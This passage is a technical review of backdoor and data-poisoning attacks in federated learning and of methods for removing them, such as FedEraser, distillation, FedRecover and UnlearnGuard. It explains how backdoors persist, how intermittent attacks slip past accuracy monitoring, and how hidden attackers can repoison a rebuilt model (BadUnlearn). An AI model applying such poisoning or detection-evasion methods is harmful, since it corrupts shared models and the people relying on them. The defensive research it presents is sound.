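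SPA did better under the same restriction, with over 98% success on all three datasets against each of six defences. Zhu and colleagues took those measurements in round 2,100, just as the attack ended, so the results show that the backdoor got in but not how long it lasted. They tested persistence in separate runs that continued to round 3,000, and SPA also stayed effective there with the defences switched on. Of the older attacks they compared, only A3FL lasted about as long. SPA's success rate was still above 90% when the runs stopped, so its backdoor lasted at least 900 rounds after the attack ended.

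The 336 rounds in the STAIN-FL results include every later round in which the model misclassified at least 25% of the triggered events, consecutive or not. Kaur and colleagues also report that the misclassification rate took 120 rounds on average to settle below 25%. The two figures conflict if "settled" means that the rate never again exceeded 25%, because it could then have been above that level in at most 120 rounds. The settling times probably come from averages over several rounds, which would hide brief returns above 25%. In the most persistent intermittent attack, the rate did not settle below 20% in the remaining 919 rounds.

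Some of that 20% may be ordinary error, because even a clean model will miss some crimes in the dark and the backdoor accuracy measure doesn't subtract those misses. The malicious agency also held more data than any of the other three, which put it in a much stronger position than one phone among thousands.

Even so, the study suggests that monitoring overall accuracy could miss intermittent attacks. They reduced accuracy on the general test set by an average of only 1.66 percentage points, within the normal variation between rounds, yet at their peak they made the model miss 56.7% of triggered events. Continuous attacks raised that peak to 77.1% but reduced accuracy by 7.51 points, enough for an operator to notice. Kaur and colleagues argue that intermittent attacks also last longer. Their mean results support this for ordinary averaging, where the miss rate from continuous attacks settled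 below 25% after 82 rounds, but not for FedProx, where this took 119 rounds for intermittent attacks and 136 for continuous ones.

### When waiting is reasonable

All these measurements begin when the last malicious client stops participating, but an operator who has found one attacker may not have found them all. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls fewer than 1% of the clients can keep a backdoor from fading.

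In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the attackers stay. Their trainers take turns updating one model, whereas trainers in standard federated learning send updates in parallel. With half of the 100 trainers malicious, fading alone barely reduced the attack's success. The success rate was 99.5% after 10,000 steps, with only occasional, temporary dips. When they also audited a random 10% of the steps and made any trainer they caught less likely to get another turn, the rate fell to 7.2% and the running time increased by less than 3%.

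Their mathematical model helps to explain why. Suppose a backdoor stops working after $n$ honest steps in a row, and any malicious step resets the count. If each step is honest with probability $q$, the expected number of steps until the backdoor stops working is

$$\frac{1 - q^n}{(1 - q)\,q^n}$$

In one of their experiments, $n$ was about 28. The formula then gives 181 steps if 90% of the trainers are honest and more than 500 million if half are. The full reset is a pessimistic assumption, but waiting for the backdoor to fade clearly depends on first removing nearly all the attackers.

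The honest clients' training settings also affect how long a backdoor lasts, as the one-weight model suggests. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, looked at 15 prominent papers on federated backdoors and found that researchers had often chosen these settings with little justification. In the published tests of A3FL, for example, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame reran the attack with a constant rate, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79% and ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9.7%. By tuning several settings together, they shortened the lifespan by up to 98.6% and lost only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, without any defence.

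Some of the persistence reported in the literature therefore comes from laboratory settings that happen to favour the attacker. The tuning also weakened the backdoor while the attacker was still active, so the experiment doesn't show that an operator could discover an attack, then raise the learning rate and get the same benefit.

Waiting for a backdoor to fade is reasonable when the model is still in training and nobody relies on it yet, especially early on, when honest updates are large. The case for waiting is stronger if the trigger resembles data that honest clients have, and if the operator knows the trigger well enough to keep testing for it. Waiting then has little downside, since training would have continued anyway. It may also be tolerable for a keyboard to suggest an odd word for another 30 rounds. But if a surveillance model overlooks assaults at night, the operator would need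 to take it out of use or repair it with methods that researchers began to publish in 2020.

### Why a low success rate is weak evidence of removal

A backdoor can return after its success rate has dropped, so an operator who measures a low rate may stop worrying too early. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of image backdoors dropped soon after the attack and then rose again, with no further malicious submissions. They attribute this to the small steps with which the attacker trains. The attacker's model stays close to the previous global model, and most models immediately around the attacker's don't contain the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps, which move the global model out of the small region where the backdoor works, and the success rate falls. But the attack has also moved the model towards a wider region where the backdoor works, and continued honest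 training is likely to end up there.

A backdoor can also sit just below the threshold at which it works. In the one-weight example with $h = 0.01$, the backdoor stops working after 277 rounds, when a quarter of the attacker's original change is still in the weight. A small change in the same direction would make it work again. Seddik and colleagues assume in their model that a backdoor that has just fallen below the threshold needs only one malicious step to work again.

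Tests cover only the triggers the operator thinks to try. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten backdoors with a single submission, each with a success rate of at least 90%, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An operator who found one of the ten and watched it fade would know little about the other nine, particularly if their phrases were rarer. In SPA and EDBA, the attacker adjusts the trigger as the model changes, so someone who recovers an early version may be testing with a pattern that was never the most effective one. Even when the trigger is known, the test set can be narrow. The success rates for the car backdoors came from 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three photographs.

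A low rate is hard to interpret without knowing what a model trained without the attacker would score on the same inputs. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, the attacker wanted any image with a certain pixel pattern to be classified as a bird. An operator should expect 10% from a clean model on that test, because 10% of the images are birds. For cars in front of a striped wall, 10% would be suspicious, because a good classifier should almost never mistake a car for a bird. The direct way to find the clean model's rate is to retrain from scratch without the attacker.

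## 2020 to 2023: Rebuilding a federated model without the malicious client

Retraining from scratch gives the operator a clean model if somebody has identified all the attackers. But every honest client has to repeat all its work, and some may be unable to. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, point out that clients with little storage may already have deleted the data they trained on.

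From 2020 onwards, researchers looked for more efficient ways to produce roughly the same model. Much of this work was motivated by privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people have their data erased, and treated removing malicious clients as an additional use. The difference matters because a client that leaves for privacy reasons will probably help with the removal, while an attacker probably won't.

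Four methods from 2020 to 2022 established the main approaches. Later researchers have tested these methods and sometimes criticized them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, still call existing unlearning methods unsatisfactory in both effectiveness and efficiency.

### Why subtracting the malicious update fails

The one-weight example used earlier for fading backdoors also shows what goes wrong with subtraction. The malicious client pushed the weight up by 2.0 in round 1. After two rounds, the poisoned weight was 1.75, while a clean weight would have been 0.75.

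Suppose the server stored the malicious update and now subtracts that step of 2.0. The result is −0.25, which is as far below the clean weight as the poisoned weight was above it. Subtraction overshoots because the honest client had already partly corrected the poison in round 2, and that correction stays in the model. The client received a weight of 2.5 and lowered it by 0.75. Without the attack, it would have received 0.5 and raised it by 0.25.

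Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, call the way each round builds on earlier updates a forward coupling of information. Wu and colleagues express the same problem as a missing term. If $s_t$ is the change that the removed client caused directly in round $t$, the model without that client is

$$w' = w - \sum_t s_t + \sum_t \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$, which they call the skew, is the difference between what the honest clients would have done in round $t$ and what they did. In the example the skew is 0.25 − (−0.75) = 1.0, and adding it to −0.25 gives the correct 0.75. The server knows $s_t$ if it kept the updates. It doesn't know the skew, and Wu and colleagues knew of no way to calculate it without training on the clients' data again.

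Subtraction becomes less accurate as honest training continues. By round 10 of the example, honest training has removed all but about 0.004 of the attacker's 2.0, so subtracting 2.0 leaves the weight almost 2.0 too low. But for a weight that honest clients hardly move, with a curvature $h$ of 0.01, the gap after two rounds is still 1.99, and subtraction misses the clean weight by only 0.01. So subtraction should work best on weights that honest training hardly changes, where durable backdoors tend to be, and do the most damage to weights that honest clients use. The example has only one weight, but it fits what Wu and colleagues found when they tried subtraction on real networks.

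Replaying the honest clients' stored updates from the initial model doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, the stored updates raise the weight by 0.5 and then lower it by 0.75, which gives −0.25 again. When Cao and colleagues tried this after real attacks, the models were little better than random guessing. Liu and colleagues tried it after removing an ordinary client, one of 20, and still got 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 57% from retraining. An ordinary client probably distorts the model less than an attacker does, so the other clients' updates contain less correction.

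### FedEraser: stored sizes and fresh directions

Liu and colleagues' own method, FedEraser, replays the stored updates but first corrects their direction. During normal training the server saves every client's update at regular intervals, for example every second round. To remove a client, it then works through the saved rounds:

1. The server goes back to the initial model, which the removed client never influenced, and applies the other clients' first saved updates as they are.
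2. For the next saved round, it sends the rebuilt model to the remaining clients. They train on it briefly, with perhaps half the usual number of passes over their data, and return new updates.
3. The server gives each client's new update the length of that client's stored update.
4. It averages the results, adds the average to the rebuilt model and moves on to the next saved round.

If $U$ is a client's stored update and $\hat U$ is its new one, both written as changes to the weights, step 3 is

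$$\tilde U = \lVert U \rVert \, \frac{\hat U}{\lVert \hat U \rVert}$$

This assumes that brief training is enough to find the direction in which the model should move, and that the size of the old update gives the distance.

The one-weight example shows where the assumption can fail. After the first round, the rebuilt weight is correct at 0.5. In the second round, the honest client correctly finds that the weight should increase. But the stored step has a length of 0.75, because the honest client was undoing the attack during the original training, so FedEraser moves the weight to 1.25 instead of 0.75. This error of 0.5 is half the error from subtraction, and in this example it shrinks over later rounds because the stored steps get smaller as training converges.

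FedEraser processes only every second round and halves the training in each of those rounds, so Liu and colleagues expected it to be four times as fast as retraining. On four small datasets with 20 clients, they measured speed-ups of 3.4 to 4.8 times. On CIFAR-10, for example, rebuilding took 751 seconds and retraining took 3,010. Test accuracy differed from that of the retrained models by 0.61% on average.

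To check that the client's influence was gone, the FedEraser paper used membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a given example was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack scored 0.951 out of 1 against the original model and 0.629 against the rebuilt one, slightly less than against a retrained model. This is reasonable evidence of privacy, but the removed client was an ordinary one with ordinary data, and the experiments contained no backdoor, so they didn't establish that FedEraser could remove one.

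It is also hard to tell from accuracy alone how much of the removed client's influence remains. When the server saved every tenth round instead of every round, accuracy on that client's data rose, and Liu and colleagues suggest that some of its influence remained in the model. On a dataset of shopping records, this accuracy rose from 81.3% to 93.7%, but accuracy on unrelated test data also rose, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model may simply have been better overall.

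In a later, less favourable comparison, *FedCARE* (2026) found that FedEraser lost accuracy on both the removed client's data and the data it was supposed to retain. FedEraser also depends on the remaining clients, which do less work than in retraining but must be available and still have their data.

### Subtraction followed by distillation

Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid involving the clients at all. They subtracted everything the malicious client had contributed, which damaged the model, and then repaired the damage on the server.

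The repair uses knowledge distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the student is the damaged model and the teacher is the old poisoned one. The server feeds both models the same unlabelled examples and trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every class. For a handwritten 7, these might show that the image looks a little like a 1 or a 9 and nothing like an 8, which is more informative than the label "7" alone. To bring out such differences, Wu and colleagues soften the probabilities with a temperature $T$:

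$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. A higher $T$ makes the probabilities more even, so the student learns more from the classes to which the teacher assigns low probability.

A poisoned model can still serve as a teacher if the server's examples don't contain the trigger, because its outputs on those examples won't show the backdoor. Distillation relies on a large network being able to give the same answers on clean inputs with different weights. The one-weight example can't represent this, because the student could match the teacher only by copying the poisoned weight.

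In the first experiments, one of ten clients was malicious, except in the traffic sign experiment, where it was one of five. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on normal inputs, then the attack success rate, both as percentages.

| Model | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 98.0 / 99.7 | 80.8 / 99.4 | 93.0 / 100 |
| After subtraction | 52.2 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 | 3.9 / 0 |
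| After distillation | 97.7 / 0 | 78.8 / 6.4 | 92.1 / 0 |
| Retrained from scratch | 98.2 / 0 | 79.5 / 7.0 | 92.7 / 0 |

The zeros after subtraction are weaker evidence than they look. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a model with 10.0% accuracy does no better than guessing, and it could easily fail to give the attacker's answer without having lost the backdoor in any useful sense. The figures after distillation are more convincing because the model works again by then. The remaining 6.4% on CIFAR-10 is not a concern, since the attacker wanted trucks classified as cars and a model retrained without the attacker makes that mistake 7.0% of the time.

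In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues later extended the tests to more networks and to film and business reviews. They argue that subtracting the attacker's updates guarantees that the backdoor is removed, since only those updates could have put it there. But the honest clients' updates also depend on the attacker's, which is why distillation is necessary. Honest clients computed their updates on a backdoored model, and Dai and Li's results suggest that some honest training helps preserve a backdoor.

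Their comparisons suggest that distillation does more of the removal than this argument implies. In one, they skipped subtraction and trained a student from random starting weights. The backdoor largely failed to transfer on most of the image models, with an attack success rate of 0.5% on MNIST. The random start did worse on MobileNet, a more complex network, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.4% and attack success 14.7%, compared with 79.4% and 4.4% when the student started from the subtracted model. Subtraction may therefore be most useful for giving distillation a good starting point. It breaks the backdoor but leaves much of what the network has learned in a form that distillation can restore.

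They also tested letting the honest clients continue training. On MNIST this reduced attack success only from 98.9% to 77.2%, and on the two review datasets it stayed at 100%. Subtraction followed by honest training worked about as well as distillation but took longer and required the clients to take part.

The effect of missing an attacker depended on whether the attackers shared a trigger. When four attackers planted separate backdoors, subtracting one attacker's updates left the other three backdoors working, but distillation then reduced them all to a low level. When each of the four planted a piece of a single larger trigger, the complete trigger still worked after Wu and colleagues removed one attacker and applied distillation. They had to remove at least two attackers to get rid of it.

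The method needs little storage, because the server can keep a running total for each client instead of every update. It mainly requires suitable data on the server. In these experiments, the server had as many examples as a client, drawn from the same dataset, which is a generous assumption. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) note in the survey *Federated Unlearning* that such data may be hard to get for some tasks.

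The data also has to be nearly free of triggers. On MNIST, distillation stayed safe over ten repetitions as long as fewer than 10% of the server's examples contained the trigger. Wu and colleagues consider this a comfortable margin even for triggers that occur naturally, since they counted only 21 striped cars among 6,000 CIFAR-10 images. But the 10% limit comes from one simple dataset with an artificial pattern, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't check how often it occurs.

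### Removal with the departing client's help

In another paper called *Federated Unlearning*, Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) proposed a method in which the departing client reverses its own training. It needs no stored updates and no data on the server. They designed it for cases where one member wants to withdraw from a small group of organisations, such as hospitals or banks.

The departing client $i$ first works out the average of the other $N - 1$ clients' most recent models. It can do this alone, by taking its own last model out of the global average:

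$$w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(N w^T - w_i^{T-1}\right)$$

This reference model still contains client $i$'s influence, because the other clients trained their models from a global model that already contained it. It leaves out only the client's latest contribution. The client therefore changes the weights in the direction that raises the error on its own data, the opposite of normal training.

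Without a limit, this would ruin the model. The error can grow indefinitely, and after enough steps the model would be no better than a random one. So the client has to stay within a distance $\delta$ of the reference model:

$$\max_{w} F_i(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w - w_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2 \le \delta$$

where $F_i$ is the client's own loss. Whenever a step leaves this region, the client moves the weights back to the nearest point inside it. In the experiments, $\delta$ was a third of the average distance between the reference model and a random one. The client then sends the result to the server, and the remaining clients train it for a few rounds to restore its accuracy.

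Halimi and colleagues tested this on backdoors. One of five clients had put a trigger in 66% of its images. After a single round of further training on MNIST, the model had 95.3% accuracy and an attack success rate of 11.38%, about as low as retraining achieved. Retraining took more than five rounds to get that far. The clients sent 167 MB of updates to reach 98.13% accuracy, compared with 453 MB for retraining. The reduction was larger on the other datasets, up to a factor of 24.

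This method is close to useless against an actual attacker, though, because the attacker can refuse to take part. It is worse if the attacker agrees, since everyone else's training starts from the model that the departing client sends back. Romandini and colleagues warn that a malicious client could use the unlearning step to plant a backdoor. Halimi and colleagues use backdoors in their experiments to measure forgetting when the client follows instructions.

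The method might still suit one kind of attack, in which somebody tampers with a hospital's training data and the hospital later finds out. The hospital would have every reason to cooperate, but it would need to have kept the tampered data, because raising the error on clean records would not target the backdoor.

### FedRecover: estimating what honest clients would have sent

Cao and colleagues developed FedRecover specifically to recover from poisoning. Like retraining, it starts from the initial model and goes through the same number of rounds, but in most rounds the server estimates the honest clients' updates from its records instead of asking for them.

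The server has to have saved every global model and every client's update from the original training. Call a saved model $\bar w$ and the update that a client computed on it $\bar g$. In the same round of the recovery, the server has a different model, $\hat w$, and wants to know what update $g$ the client would compute on that. The answer is

$$g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as each weight changes, averaged along the straight line from $\bar w$ to $\hat w$. This averaging makes the formula exact as long as the gradient varies smoothly. The client computed the stored update from a poisoned model, and the second term converts it into the update the client would compute from the server's current model.

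In the one-weight example, the honest gradient is $w - 1$, which rises by 1 when the weight rises by 1, so $H = 1$. With the learning rate still at 0.5, the recovery runs as follows.

| Round | Saved model $\bar w$ | Saved update $\bar g$ | Rebuilt model $\hat w$ | Estimated update | New rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 + 1 × (0 − 0) = −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 + 1 × (0.5 − 2.5) = −0.5 | 0.75 |

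The formula adds the skew that subtraction leaves out, so the result is exactly the clean weight, 0.75, with no new work by the honest client.

A real network's $H$ is far too large to write down because it has a row and a column for every weight. The classifier that Halimi and colleagues used has about 1.66 million weights, so its $H$ would need nearly 2.8 trillion entries for each client. FedRecover uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to estimate the product $H(\hat w - \bar w)$ directly from a few past observations. Each observation pairs a difference between two models with the resulting difference between a client's two updates. In the one-weight example, one pair is enough. If the honest client's gradient is 1.5 at a weight of 2.5 and −0.5 at a weight of 0.5, the gradient falls by 2 when the weight falls by 2, so $H$ is 1.

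Cao and colleagues kept just two pairs for each client, and in a network with many weights, so few pairs give information about only a few directions of change. When they tried using one estimate of $H$ for all clients, as an earlier detection method had done, the recovered model could perform close to random guessing.

To collect these pairs and to stop errors from building up, the server still has to ask clients for exact updates in some rounds. There are four kinds:

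- **Warm-up:** all remaining clients compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, which gives L-BFGS its first observations.
- **Periodic correction:** they do so again every tenth round, because old observations become less accurate as the model changes.
- **Abnormality fixing:** if an estimate contains an unusually large value, the server asks that one client for the real update. It sets the threshold from the stored updates, so that no more than one value in a million would have exceeded it in any original round.
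- **Final tuning:** all remaining clients compute exact updates in the last five rounds, because ending on an estimate can leave the model unstable.

With the default settings, the scheduled exact updates take up about 222 of a run's 2,000 rounds, so clients avoid almost 89% of the work before any abnormality fixing.

Cao and colleagues switched off the corrections one at a time on MNIST, after an attack meant to ruin general accuracy. The test error rose from 7% to 37% without periodic correction, to 26% without abnormality fixing, and only to 9% without final tuning. On shopping records, leaving out final tuning raised the error from 13% to 18%. The estimates also contributed a great deal. When the researchers kept the scheduled exact rounds but dropped the estimates in between, the error was 61%, although the clients did about the same amount of work.

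### What the error bound covers

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how far FedRecover can end up from retraining. The proof requires each client's loss to be strongly convex, which means shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point and a curvature of at least some positive number $\mu$ everywhere. The curvature must also have an upper limit, and the learning rate $\eta$ must be small enough for it. If every estimated update is within $M$ of the exact one, the recovered model $\hat w_t$ and the retrained model $w_t$ satisfy

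$$\lVert \hat w_t - w_t \rVert \le r^t \lVert \hat w_0 - w_0 \rVert + \frac{1 - r^t}{1 - r}\,\eta M, \qquad r = \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu}$$

The first term is any difference between the two starting models. It shrinks every round and is zero if the starting models are identical. The second term is the accumulated estimation error. Each round adds at most $\eta M$, and honest training keeps shrinking what earlier rounds added, so the total levels off at no more than $\eta M / (1 - r)$. If the estimates are perfect, $M$ is zero and FedRecover converges to the retrained model. The proof also assumes ordinary weighted averaging, no abnormality fixing and detection of every malicious client.

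This guarantee weakens as the curvature falls. In the one-weight example, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, the final error is at most about 1.7 times $M$. With a curvature of 0.01, the limit is about 200 times $M$, and it grows without bound as the curvature approaches zero. Real networks have many nearly flat directions and no single lowest point, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for neural networks and rely on experiments there.

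### FedRecover's results and costs

The experiments used two image datasets, the shopping records, and motion data from smartphones. There were 30 clients for the motion data and 100 for each of the other datasets. By default, a fifth of the clients were malicious and attacked in every round.

In one test, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in a digit classifier, triggered by a few white pixels in the corner of the image. The server combined updates with the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values for each weight before averaging. The attack success rate was 1.00 before recovery. FedRecover reduced it to 0.01 with a test error of 7%. Retraining gave the same figures, but FedRecover required 88% less computation and communication from the average client. In a similar backdoor test, the reduction for individual clients ranged from 88.5% to 88.9%, so no client had to do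 much more than the others.

The 88% figure comes from comparing FedRecover with retraining in which clients process one small batch of data per round. If clients process more batches per round, retraining needs fewer rounds. With 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times the computation. An operator whose clients have plenty of computing power but slow connections might therefore prefer to retrain.

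Another option was to fine-tune the poisoned model on clean data held by the server. On MNIST, this needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and accuracy was much worse when the server's mix of digits differed from the clients'.

FedRecover shifts much of the burden to the server, which has to store a copy of every update. The experiments needed up to 200 GB of storage. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds of training ResNet-20, an image classifier, would need about 100 TB, which they regard as acceptable for a data centre. But ResNet-20 is a very small network, and storage grows in proportion to model size, so a model a thousand times larger would need about 100,000 TB.

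The server also has to start keeping records before anyone knows there has been an attack, and it has to link each update to the client that sent it, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Cao and colleagues concede that anyone who broke into the server after training could learn more about the clients than if the server had kept no records.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reduces storage and computation by saving only the most influential rounds and clients and restarting from a later model that the attackers had barely affected.

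### When detection is imperfect

FedRecover relies on a detector's list of malicious clients, which may be wrong. Cao and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients that the detector missed and the share of honest clients that it wrongly flagged, each from zero to one half. The missed attackers continued to attack whenever the server requested an exact update. FedRecover's test error stayed almost the same as that of retraining, except when the server used ordinary averaging and the detector missed at least 40% of the attackers. The amount of work it saved clients also stayed about the same.

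The retrained models in this comparison were trained with the same missed attackers, so matching them means that FedRecover added little further damage, but doesn't mean that its model was clean. The test also used an attack that lowers overall accuracy, which an operator would notice more easily than a backdoor.

Cao and colleagues separately tested backdoor attacks in which the attackers missed by the detector knew about the recovery and scaled up their updates to compensate for the lost clients. If the detector had caught half of the attackers, for example, the rest doubled their scaling. The attack success rate stayed low, and the test error rose slightly.

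They attribute the resistance to missed attackers to clients sending exact updates in only a small number of rounds. That explanation is incomplete, because a missed attacker's stored updates also enter the server's estimates in all the other rounds. The trimmed mean probably helped in the backdoor test. It discarded the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each weight, and with 20 attackers by default, the missed ones would have been too few to get past it by sending extreme values alone.

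The attackers in all these tests used methods designed to poison ordinary training. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) introduced an attack on the recovery itself, in which subtly altered updates evade detection and disrupt the unlearning.

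## 2021 to 2026: Where removal from a trained model fails

FedRecover and the other rebuilding methods try to match the result of retraining, which removes the poison only if the operator has found all of it. A method that takes less computation must also come close to that result when the data being removed is poisoned, and poisoned data can behave quite differently from the ordinary data used in privacy tests. From 2021 onwards, researchers found both kinds of failure and also built attacks on the removal procedure itself.

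### When some of the poison goes unnoticed

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied operators who have found only part of the poison. They worked with individual training examples in ordinary centralised training, not with clients. If $S_m$ is the set of manipulated examples and $S_f$ is the part that somebody has identified, the identified fraction is

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

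When a person asks a company to erase their data, $\alpha$ is 1, because the request specifies what to remove. After an attack, $\alpha$ is usually lower, so retraining on the remaining data means training on the rest of the poison again. Goel and colleagues call removal under these conditions corrective unlearning. They judge a method by the model's accuracy on inputs that the attack affects, such as images with the trigger, and by its accuracy on all other inputs.

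In one test, 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (1%) were given a small white patch and relabeled as one fixed class. Between 10% and 100% of the 500 were then revealed to each removal method. Retraining without the revealed images had no effect on the backdoor when less than 80% were revealed, and even 80% was not enough to remove it. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, about one in every 500, and a network that starts from random weights still learns the backdoor from them.

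Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which edits the existing model instead of retraining it, did much better. For each weight, it estimates how strongly the model's error depends on that weight, first for the identified poison and then for the remaining data. SSD shrinks the weights for which the ratio of the first estimate to the second is unusually high. A few weights had ratios of around 800. SSD removed the effect of the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images (50 images) identified. All the poisoned images share the same link between the white patch and the wrong label, so a sample of them is enough to locate the weights responsible.

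SSD failed completely on a second attack, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog images. No ratio reached 200, which suggests that the damage was spread over many weights. Retraining, however, improved steadily on this attack as they revealed more of the swapped labels. Even where SSD worked, it lowered accuracy on inputs without the trigger, by an average of 8.9 percentage points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10.

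An operator who doesn't know what kind of attack took place therefore can't easily choose between the two, or even find good settings for one. The correct labels for the poisoned examples may be unavailable, so Goel and colleagues picked settings by combining overall accuracy with the share of identified examples on which the model changed its answer. With more than two classes, a changed answer may still be wrong. On a medical dataset with two classes, a method that pushes the model away from the manipulated labels worked well when little of the poison had been identified.

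The revealed examples were also a random sample of the poisoned data, whereas an operator of a federated system is more likely to find everything from one client and nothing from its accomplices. If the accomplices use the same trigger, one client's updates might still reveal the weights involved, but these experiments didn't test that.

### When a method only approximates retraining

Removal can fail even when every poisoned example is known. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. They tested an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, and a language model, GPT-2 with 355 million weights, on judging whether film reviews were positive. No method matched retraining across the attacks.

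The results varied most clearly when the attacker wanted to lower general accuracy. The following figures are for 1,250 poisoned images (2.5% of the training set) and ten passes over the data.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned | 69.62% |
| Trained further on the clean data | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, which learns selectively from the old model | 84.15% |
| Last layers trained further on the clean data | 63.80% |
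| Last layers retrained from random weights | 43.26% |
| Trained in reverse on the poison | 10% |
| Retrained from scratch | 89.24% |

Three of the five methods left the model less accurate than the attack had. Further training on clean data worked fairly well against this attack but typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe SCRUB as a complete failure against this attack, which is hard to reconcile with its gain of more than 14 points.

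Success on one type of model didn't carry over to another. Training in reverse reduced the effect of targeted poison on the image classifier but brought no similar improvement on GPT-2. Adding random noise during further training helped against one kind of poison when GPT-2 had a classification layer, but failed against targeted poison when GPT-2 wrote its answer as text.

To measure what remained after removal, Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a harmless kind of poison. They added random noise $\xi$ of scale $\varepsilon$ to some training inputs and kept a copy of it. After unlearning, they took the gradient $g$ of the model's error with respect to the clean version of each input, which gives the direction of change that would raise the error fastest, and compared it with the noise:

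$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert}$$

These values average about zero if the model retains no trace of the noise, and higher if it was trained on the noisy inputs. By this measure, none of the eight methods fully removed the poison from the image classifier, although most looked successful under standard membership inference. FedEraser's original evaluation relied on membership inference, so its evidence of removal is weaker than it seemed. However, the noise test can't check whether a real attacker's data has been removed, because the tester has to plant the noise before training.

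Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Poison moves the model further than the same amount of ordinary data, so a method limited to a few steps may not be able to bring it back. The poison also moves the model in directions that clean data hardly affects, as in the one-weight example when $h$ is close to zero. They conclude that a method must use the poisoned examples to undo the shift. Their evidence comes from linear and logistic regression, which have a single best solution and make the shift easy to measure. This evidence is consistent with the failures of deep networks but doesn't prove what caused them.

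The eight methods were general, so the study doesn't rule out better results from methods designed for federated learning. *FedCARE* reports an attack success rate of 0% after removing a backdoor, with 79.42% accuracy on normal inputs. In the same comparison, two other federated methods left the success rate above 25%. One was NoT, which reverses the sign of every weight in the network's first layer and then relies on the remaining clients to restore accuracy. But Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) ran their own implementation of NoT in the backdoor tests for *FedUP* and found that it removed the attackers' influence, though slowly.

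Differences in the details of the attacks may explain these disagreements. *MUBox* (2025), which evaluated centralised methods and also assumed that the operator had identified all the poison, found that results varied widely between attacks and settings. One method maintained accuracy when it had to remove 2,500 mislabelled images but not when it had to remove 5,000. A published success rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the repaired model against the actual attack.

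### Attackers who wait for the rebuild

FedRecover and FedEraser both ask the remaining clients for new updates, which gives any attacker still among them another chance to poison the model. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* describes BadUnlearn, which exploits this. In this attack, some malicious clients behave honestly throughout the original training, so there is no malicious behavior to detect. They attack only when the server removes their accomplices and begins to rebuild the model.

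The malicious clients aim to bring the rebuilt model back to the poisoned one. Each takes the poisoned model's weights, lowers the positive ones and raises the negative ones by the same amount, and submits the result as its update. The attacker adjusts that amount so that the combined update comes as close as possible to the poisoned model.

The server can't avoid this by replaying stored updates without correction, as Cao and colleagues had already found. In the BadUnlearn experiments, uncorrected replay gave a test error of 0.85 to 0.90, about as bad as guessing, while retraining gave 0.05 to 0.07.

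The BadUnlearn researchers' defence, UnlearnGuard, estimates client updates in the same way as FedRecover and then checks each estimate against the client's own history. Let $\bar g^t$ be the estimate for round $t$, and let $\tilde g$ be the updates the client sent during the original training. The server accepts the estimate if

$$\max_{t_1} \lVert \bar g^{\,t} - \tilde g^{\,t_1} \rVert \le \max_{t_2, t_3} \lVert \tilde g^{\,t_2} - \tilde g^{\,t_3} \rVert$$

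where all three indices run from round $t-r$ to round $t$, and $r$ is 5 in the experiments. In other words, the estimate may not be further from any recent stored update than the stored updates are from each other. If a client's recent updates were 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, their widest gap is 0.5. The server would accept an estimate of 1.3 but reject 2.0, which is 1.0 away from the smallest. When it rejects an estimate, it asks the client for the exact update.

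A second version compares directions instead of distances and rescales each accepted estimate to the typical length of the client's past updates. As printed, its rule sets an upper limit on how similar the directions may be, so an estimate pointing the opposite way would pass. The intended rule was presumably a lower limit.

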